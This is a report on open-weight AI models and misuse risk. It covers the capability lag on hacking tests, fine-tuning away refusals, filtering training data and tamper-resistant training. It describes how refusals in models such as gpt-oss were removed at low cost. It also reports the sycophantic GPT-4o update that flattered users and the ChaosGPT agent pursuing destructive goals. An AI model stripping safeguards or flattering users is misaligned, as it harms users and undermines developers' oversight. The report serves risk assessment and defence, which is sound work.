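# Open-weight AI models and the difficulty of keeping capable AI out of the hands of malicious actors

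## What is an open-weight model, and what does its developer give up by releasing it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are all open-weight. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and customers send their requests to a service that the developer controls. Most of the usual measures against misuse of AI rely on that service. Once the weights are public, a criminal can run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, and the developer can't take the model back.

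A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its public download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It was the largest open-weight model in the world in November 2026, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. The software that does the arithmetic is free, so anyone who has the file can run the model if they can get hold of big enough computers.

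### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Training sets the values of the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the right answer slightly more likely. This is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

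After that first stage, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage for the models in ChatGPT. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more common. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes from this kind of training. That habit is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate "refusal" component that a developer could lock.

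Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or teach it something new. It costs far less than training from scratch, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it. Most people who do it have ordinary reasons. For example, the display manufacturer BOE built a factory model on top of Chinese open models. By late 2026 people had built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

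Inference is running the model to get answers or actions from it, which doesn't change the weights. Small models can run on a personal device, while the largest need specialised hardware.

### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with everything needed to study and rebuild it, under a licence with few restrictions. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions. Meta's Llama licences are restrictive enough that Bengio and colleagues don't count the models as open source. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss under a standard permissive licence. A few projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, release everything.

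Access to closed models also varies. A developer may keep a model entirely internal, offer it only inside an app, or let other companies' software send it requests through an interface called an API. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data and the developer trains the model on its own machines.

For misuse, the important distinction is whether a model's weights have been released. Training data and code help scientists understand why a model behaves as it does, but someone can use the model for fraud without them. Licence terms matter even less, because a ban on criminal use will not deter someone who is already planning a crime.

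### Which safeguards survive release

Whether a safeguard remains in place after release depends mostly on where it is implemented, because the download includes anything stored in the weights but nothing that runs on the developer's servers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because it was effectively a closed model at first. According to Kimi's announcement, customers could reach it only through Moonshot's own apps and API from 23 October 2026, and the full weights were to follow by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have used every control available to the developer of a closed model.

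An open-weight model is released with its refusal training intact, so someone who runs it as published will meet the same refusals as a customer of the official app. But anyone with a copy can train the refusals away, often cheaply. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous.

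A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock. Moonshot did this with hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the hacking data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. This put the released model below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's rival open model, in line with Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what is freely available. But it still solved more than twice as many tasks as the previous Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%.

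Filters are programs separate from the model, often small AI models themselves, that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. On a closed service, the user has to fool them to get a dangerous answer. A developer can publish its filters alongside an open model's weights, and a company that builds a customer helpline on the model has good reason to use them, but a malicious user can run the model without them.

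The developer also gives up the ability to monitor use. A closed developer can review weeks of an account's activity and notice a pattern that no single request would reveal. The developer of an open model has no such activity to review, so it can't detect abuse or trace a particular attack back to a user, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases the open GLM models.

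Developers check identities and ban users through accounts, but a person who downloads a model doesn't need an account to run it. Some people instead use an open model through an inference provider, a company that runs such models on its own computers and sells access. They have an account with the provider, which decides how much to ask them and what to forbid.

Releasing the weights also means giving up the ability to fix every copy of the model later. When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it changes the model once and every customer gets the change. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to switch. Careful businesses probably will, but anyone exploiting the flaw has a reason to keep the old copy.

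Closed models can be misused too. Bengio and colleagues found that people who try to get around the safeguards of AI models still succeed at a high rate. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can then fix the weakness or close the user's account.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model that was then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It had removed the faulty version for all users within five days of the first rollout.

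In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month, and they contrast it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI was able to roll back. Nothing comparable had gone wrong with gpt-oss-120b, but if something had, OpenAI could not have reversed the release. In the document that accompanied the model, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune it to get past its refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

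The GPT-4o episode also shows the limits of testing before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, and the company overruled a few expert testers who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The problem became obvious only once the public had the model. A closed developer can treat the release as one more test and fix the problems it reveals, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

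Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. Deletion does little to stop a motivated person, since anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or upload it somewhere else. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never undo the release.

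### Who publishes the leading open models, and why

The leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models by downloads, derived models, share of the inference market and performance, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as the most capable as of September 2026. On the index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

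One reason a developer might give away a model that was expensive to build is a shortage of computers to run it. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, writes that publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so it could spread much further than Moonshot's hardware allowed and compete with the closed American systems. The developer can still earn money by hosting the model, selling agent services or fine-tuning it for clients.

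There is also a political motive. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) presents open weights as China's answer to a Western "oligopoly" and as a way to bring AI to poorer countries. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so the article is better evidence of how the Chinese government wants the policy to be seen than of why any particular company follows it.

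American firms publish open models as well. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December 2026. By the company's own figures, it ranks first among American open models on seven coding tests, though it is behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on some of them. Amazon says it released Ergo because customers want control over the model, which they can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Amazon also earns money from customers who don't want to run the model themselves, since it sells Ergo through its cloud service and is offering a faster version on its own chips, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

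All of these motives reward wide distribution, and the developer bears little of the cost if a stranger misuses a copy.

### Four ways to misuse a model

"Misusing an open model" covers several activities that differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest way to misuse an open-weight model is to run it as released. It will still refuse some requests, but plenty of criminal work consists of requests that look innocent, like translating a message or fixing a piece of software. Certain wordings can also get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. These work on closed models too, but someone with a private copy can try thousands of wordings without anyone noticing the failures.

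A more ambitious person can alter the model, either to remove its refusals or to make it better at something harmful. Tse and colleagues argue that for the very largest models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The argument is fair, but they also note that one altered copy can spread to many users. Those users need only the means to run it, because someone else has already done the altering.

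A third option is to build an agent, a program that gives a model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and repeatedly feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next one. This doesn't require changing the weights. In April 2023 an anonymous person gave Auto-GPT, a free program of this kind, a list of goals that included destroying humanity. The resulting agent, ChaosGPT, did no more than search the web for information about powerful weapons, try to enlist another AI agent and post menacing messages on Twitter.

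ChaosGPT is weak evidence of danger, and it may well have been a joke. It does show that if a tool is easy to get, somebody will give it the worst goal they can think of, for whatever reason. ChaosGPT ran on a closed model, so every step passed through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could have cut off the account at any moment. A person repeating the stunt in late 2026 could use a downloaded model far more capable than anything available in 2023, and there would be no account for the developer to cut off.

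The last option is to train a model from scratch, which would free the attacker from depending on any developer. But a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which lone individuals and nearly all criminal gangs cannot afford. The models they can use therefore depend on what well-funded developers publish or fail to protect. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

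## How far do open models trail the best closed ones?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months at hacking, the ability governments have measured most closely. The figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) since 2023. Estimates of the gap in general ability range from about four to eight months.

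The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers give a new open model a set of tasks, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two release dates. If an open model from June performs like the best closed models from February, the lag is four months. The result depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. It also gives the lag only on the day the open model is released, and the lag then grows with time until somebody releases a better open model.

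### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. Each was a contender for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. AISI groups the tasks by the expertise they require. Eighteen suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task and could read or write up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

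At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models at hacking from four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The set had only eight expert tasks, so the evidence is weakest at the level that worries people most.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the model to find. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps without help. AISI estimates that the full chain would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

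On this hacking test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan.

On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag there was therefore more than seven months, but the headline figure of four to seven months excludes that result. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. That's statistically reasonable, but the longer lags deserve some weight because a 20-hour attack is much closer to a real break-in than a single puzzle is.

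AISI also reports that the lag has narrowed. In its internal evaluations, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. The two 2026 models were both less than six months behind on the narrow tasks, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if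 it stalls at the same step every time.

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. An attacker with a particular target might well make that effort. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model's success there is weak evidence that it could breach a well-defended company.

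### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Also in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives results for two tests.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models earn credit for reaching milestones, the last of which is the ability to run arbitrary code on the target.

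Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was wider at the last milestone, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none. In a test like this, partial credit overstates how much a weak model would help an attacker, who usually has little use for two-thirds of an exploit.

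On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of its ten runs, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten runs.

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, ten would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the victim. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

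The institutes call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

They also switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, to see what those models could do at full strength. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The lag therefore compares what the models can do, rather than what a criminal can get out of them. Someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may already find the best open model more useful for an attack.

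### Did the April jump reach open models on schedule?

The lag can be used as a forecast and tested against events in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI counted its performance and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. If open models still trail by four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November. AISI itself did not make this prediction, and wrote in July that its results couldn't show whether open models would repeat the jump.

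Kimi K3 arrived just before the window opened, with its weights due by 27 July, and it fell short. It could complete the same range, but only once in ten runs. On ExploitBench it was well behind too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier that month, gives Mythos Preview a score of 57% and GPT-5.5 one of 41%, against Kimi K3's 32% in the joint evaluation. (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, so differences of a few points between the two mean little.)

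The better candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close without finishing. Neither completed Zero Energy, the hardest range.

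Three successes in only ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results don't show that the open model is better. They support little more than calling its performance comparable.

Still, the forecast held up for attacks on networks. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June. If it is at least as good as the April preview, then open-weight models had reached April's level by November, at the late end of the forecast window. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Mythos 5 by about four months at its launch in October and by about five when its weights were released, which is the date that matters for misuse. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. Each successful attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. It achieved these results even though Moonshot AI had deliberately reduced its skill at writing exploits before release.

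It is less clear whether open models have matched the other half of the April jump. Kimi K3 did worst at writing exploits for browser flaws, and its successor's good results on the ranges don't prove that it has closed that gap.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range's designers had not deliberately built in a route, so the models had to find their own. If open models trail by four to seven months, they would match this result between April and July 2027. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, which gives defenders at most about a year to prepare.

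### What shortens the lag, and what could lengthen it

Catching up is easier than leading because the first developer to reach an ability has to find out whether it's possible and which of many approaches works. Followers already know it's possible, and they can read the published research and study their competitors' open models.

Open developers may not even need a new base model to make large improvements. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base as Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. Moonshot AI says it gave the new version substantially more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. If most of the improvement on the ranges came from that stage, an open developer can make a model much more capable without repeating the most expensive part of training.

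Distillation is a more contentious shortcut. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which saves it the hard work of finding good answers itself. Because closed developers sell access to their models, a competitor can buy these answers without seeing the weights. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

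The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. This is plausible, but it is the outlet's explanation, not a finding of the two institutes.

Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that distillation limits a model's hacking ability. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability when CAISI tested it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges a few months later. If Moonshot did distil Fable, that didn't limit its models' hacking ability for long.

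Closed developers can make distillation harder by restricting who uses their best models and for what, which limits the answers competitors can copy. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin, and in December the company announced that it would stop letting anyone use Claude to help break encryption. But if developers keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, the lag between open and closed models becomes harder to interpret, because a model's release date no longer shows when the ability first existed.

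A shortage of computing power could also lengthen the lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, lists factors that will determine the future gap, including how much computing power and data frontier training requires and how much computing power open developers can access. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If he is right, Moonshot caught up as quickly as it did partly because of hardware that the US is trying to withhold.

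Developers' willingness to publish their model weights is the factor that could change fastest. A handful of companies produce the leading open models. If they kept their next models closed, the open-weight lag would start growing immediately, even though the companies had fallen no further behind.

### Biology and other abilities

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and estimates of the gap do vary with what is measured. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two estimates for general ability in 2025. On an index that combines eight tests of maths, coding, reasoning and languages, open models trailed by four months. When models were compared by the length of task they could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, open models trailed by up to eight months. AISI offers two possible reasons for the difference. Developers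 behind the frontier may tune their models harder for popular tests, or open models may have more trouble with long tasks. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 would fit the second explanation.

CAISI combines many tests into a single scale, on which a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve it about 91% of the time. On this kind of overall measure, CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while AISI found a five-month gap on narrow hacking tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

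The individual scores from CAISI, in percent, show how uneven the gap is:

| Test | Ability | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
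| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The near-tie in maths is not very informative because every model gets almost everything right, which leaves a better one no room to score higher. PortBench is more informative. CAISI keeps that test private, so developers can't train their models on it, and GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview. Z.AI had described its model's coding ability as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

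None of these evaluations estimates how far open models trail closed ones in biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test scored only willingness and detail, so a wrong answer would have counted the same as an equally detailed correct one.

The nearest substitutes are the two science tests in the table, which include biology questions. GLM-5.2 was within nine points of the best closed model on FrontierScience and within about four on GPQA Diamond, so open models probably aren't far behind on textbook knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also supports this conclusion. It reports that closed models first beat biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended questions in early 2024, so even a two-year lag would have brought open models to that level by early 2026.

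Answering questions and helping someone fix a failing experiment are different skills, and an open model could be close to the frontier in one and far behind in the other. AISI has tests for both, including tests of written laboratory procedures and troubleshooting advice, but its two 2026 studies of how far open models lag cover only hacking.

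## Can safeguards last once the weights are public?

Every known safeguard can be removed from a published model with enough effort, though some take far more effort than others. Trained refusals give the least protection, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove them cheaply, though doing so sometimes makes the model's answers worse. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works much better, at least for biology and in small models. When Moonshot AI left out hacking knowledge in October 2026, its model came out only slightly less capable.

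Some open models rarely refuse requests even before anyone modifies them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

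### Declining to help and being unable to help

A model that refuses a request may still have the ability to answer it in its weights, and removing the refusal exposes that ability. If the model lacks the ability, an attacker has to train it in, which takes suitable data and the skill to use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. That would explain why refusals are so easy to remove.

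A model can do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it refuses to answer or because it lacks the ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained it further, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. It still fell short of the experts on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that skill, so that shortfall was a real lack of ability.

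A developer who tests only the version it plans to publish can't tell the two apart, and most developers test only that version. Casper and colleagues knew of just one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company played the part of an attacker training the model further. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training on a finished model but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

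OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its risk framework also tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but OpenAI left that out because gpt-oss was far below the level of concern.

The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. So if the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too. The researchers also compared it with three open models available at the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

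In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the strongest open model tested. But the fairest comparison is probably between the open models as released. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

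Training made less difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges and tested it on harder ones it hadn't seen. Its score rose so little that the change could have been due to chance, and it stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly, using its tools incorrectly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

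OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

This is a much more demanding test than counting refusals. The researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead, which makes their conclusion safer. But an attacker might do better than they did, because their training data was fairly small and they didn't try teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

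The safeguards on gpt-oss didn't hold. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI could still release it because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without them. The bigger problem is that this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. In the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could make progress on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By late 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was completing whole attacks on AISI's simulated networks, which are different but not easy.

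Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each new model with those already available. A series of open releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, even if no single release seemed risky enough to stop. They recommend also assessing absolute risk.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model can relearn to comply so easily, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on versions from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

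The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A simple program searched for terms on a list of suspicious words and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the collection. A small AI model could then read the rest and decide which documents really belonged to the dangerous area. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the material used in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the extra computation is a weak reason not to do it.

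To avoid handling dangerous information, the researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss in the unrelated abilities that the researchers tested.

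The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has read a small batch of text.) At the end, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the knowledge. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

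That's an impressive improvement, but 10,000 steps is still a small amount of training. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues think some attacks of this length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

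O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text to train on. The question set and the matching collection of documents cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless. Data that taught a model to help with a real weapon would presumably take rarer expertise to produce. It is still unclear how good the data would have to be, so this obstacle could be large or small.

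Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models then did well, because they could read and reason normally and lacked only the facts.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information can be found with a web search, the attacker could read it without the model's help, so the model adds less. But the attacker would still need to know which paper to look for and what to make of it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching within their own field. They suspect the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a model ignorant of the field would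 be a worse assistant than one that knew it, even if it could search the literature.

The more serious doubt is whether filtering works on much larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment, which weren't competitive even with other models of their own size. Larger models may learn a fact from fewer mentions, so that a few documents missed by the filter would be enough. They may also infer some dangerous facts from harmless ones. Going by Casper and colleagues' review, nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model close to the size of the leading open ones.

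The closest example is gpt-oss itself, and the result is discouraging. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and used about half as much text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

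This result is more compatible with the earlier experiment than it seems. Halving the amount of training data on a subject is very different from removing it all, because a model trained on a fact fifty times will probably recall it about as well as one trained on it a hundred times. Casper and colleagues take the two results to mean that filtering can work, depending on how the developer does it.

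### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. One approach scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a dangerous subject comes up. Another trains the model against simulated tampering, in the hope that real tampering will fail.

The results depend heavily on who does the testing. Developers of these defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues looked at tests by other teams and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many failed within dozens. This is common in security, because inventors test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, and attackers can use others. Developers have trained most tamper-resistant models against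 only a narrow range of attacks.

The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and make its writing less fluent. A developer that wants people to use its model won't accept much of either.

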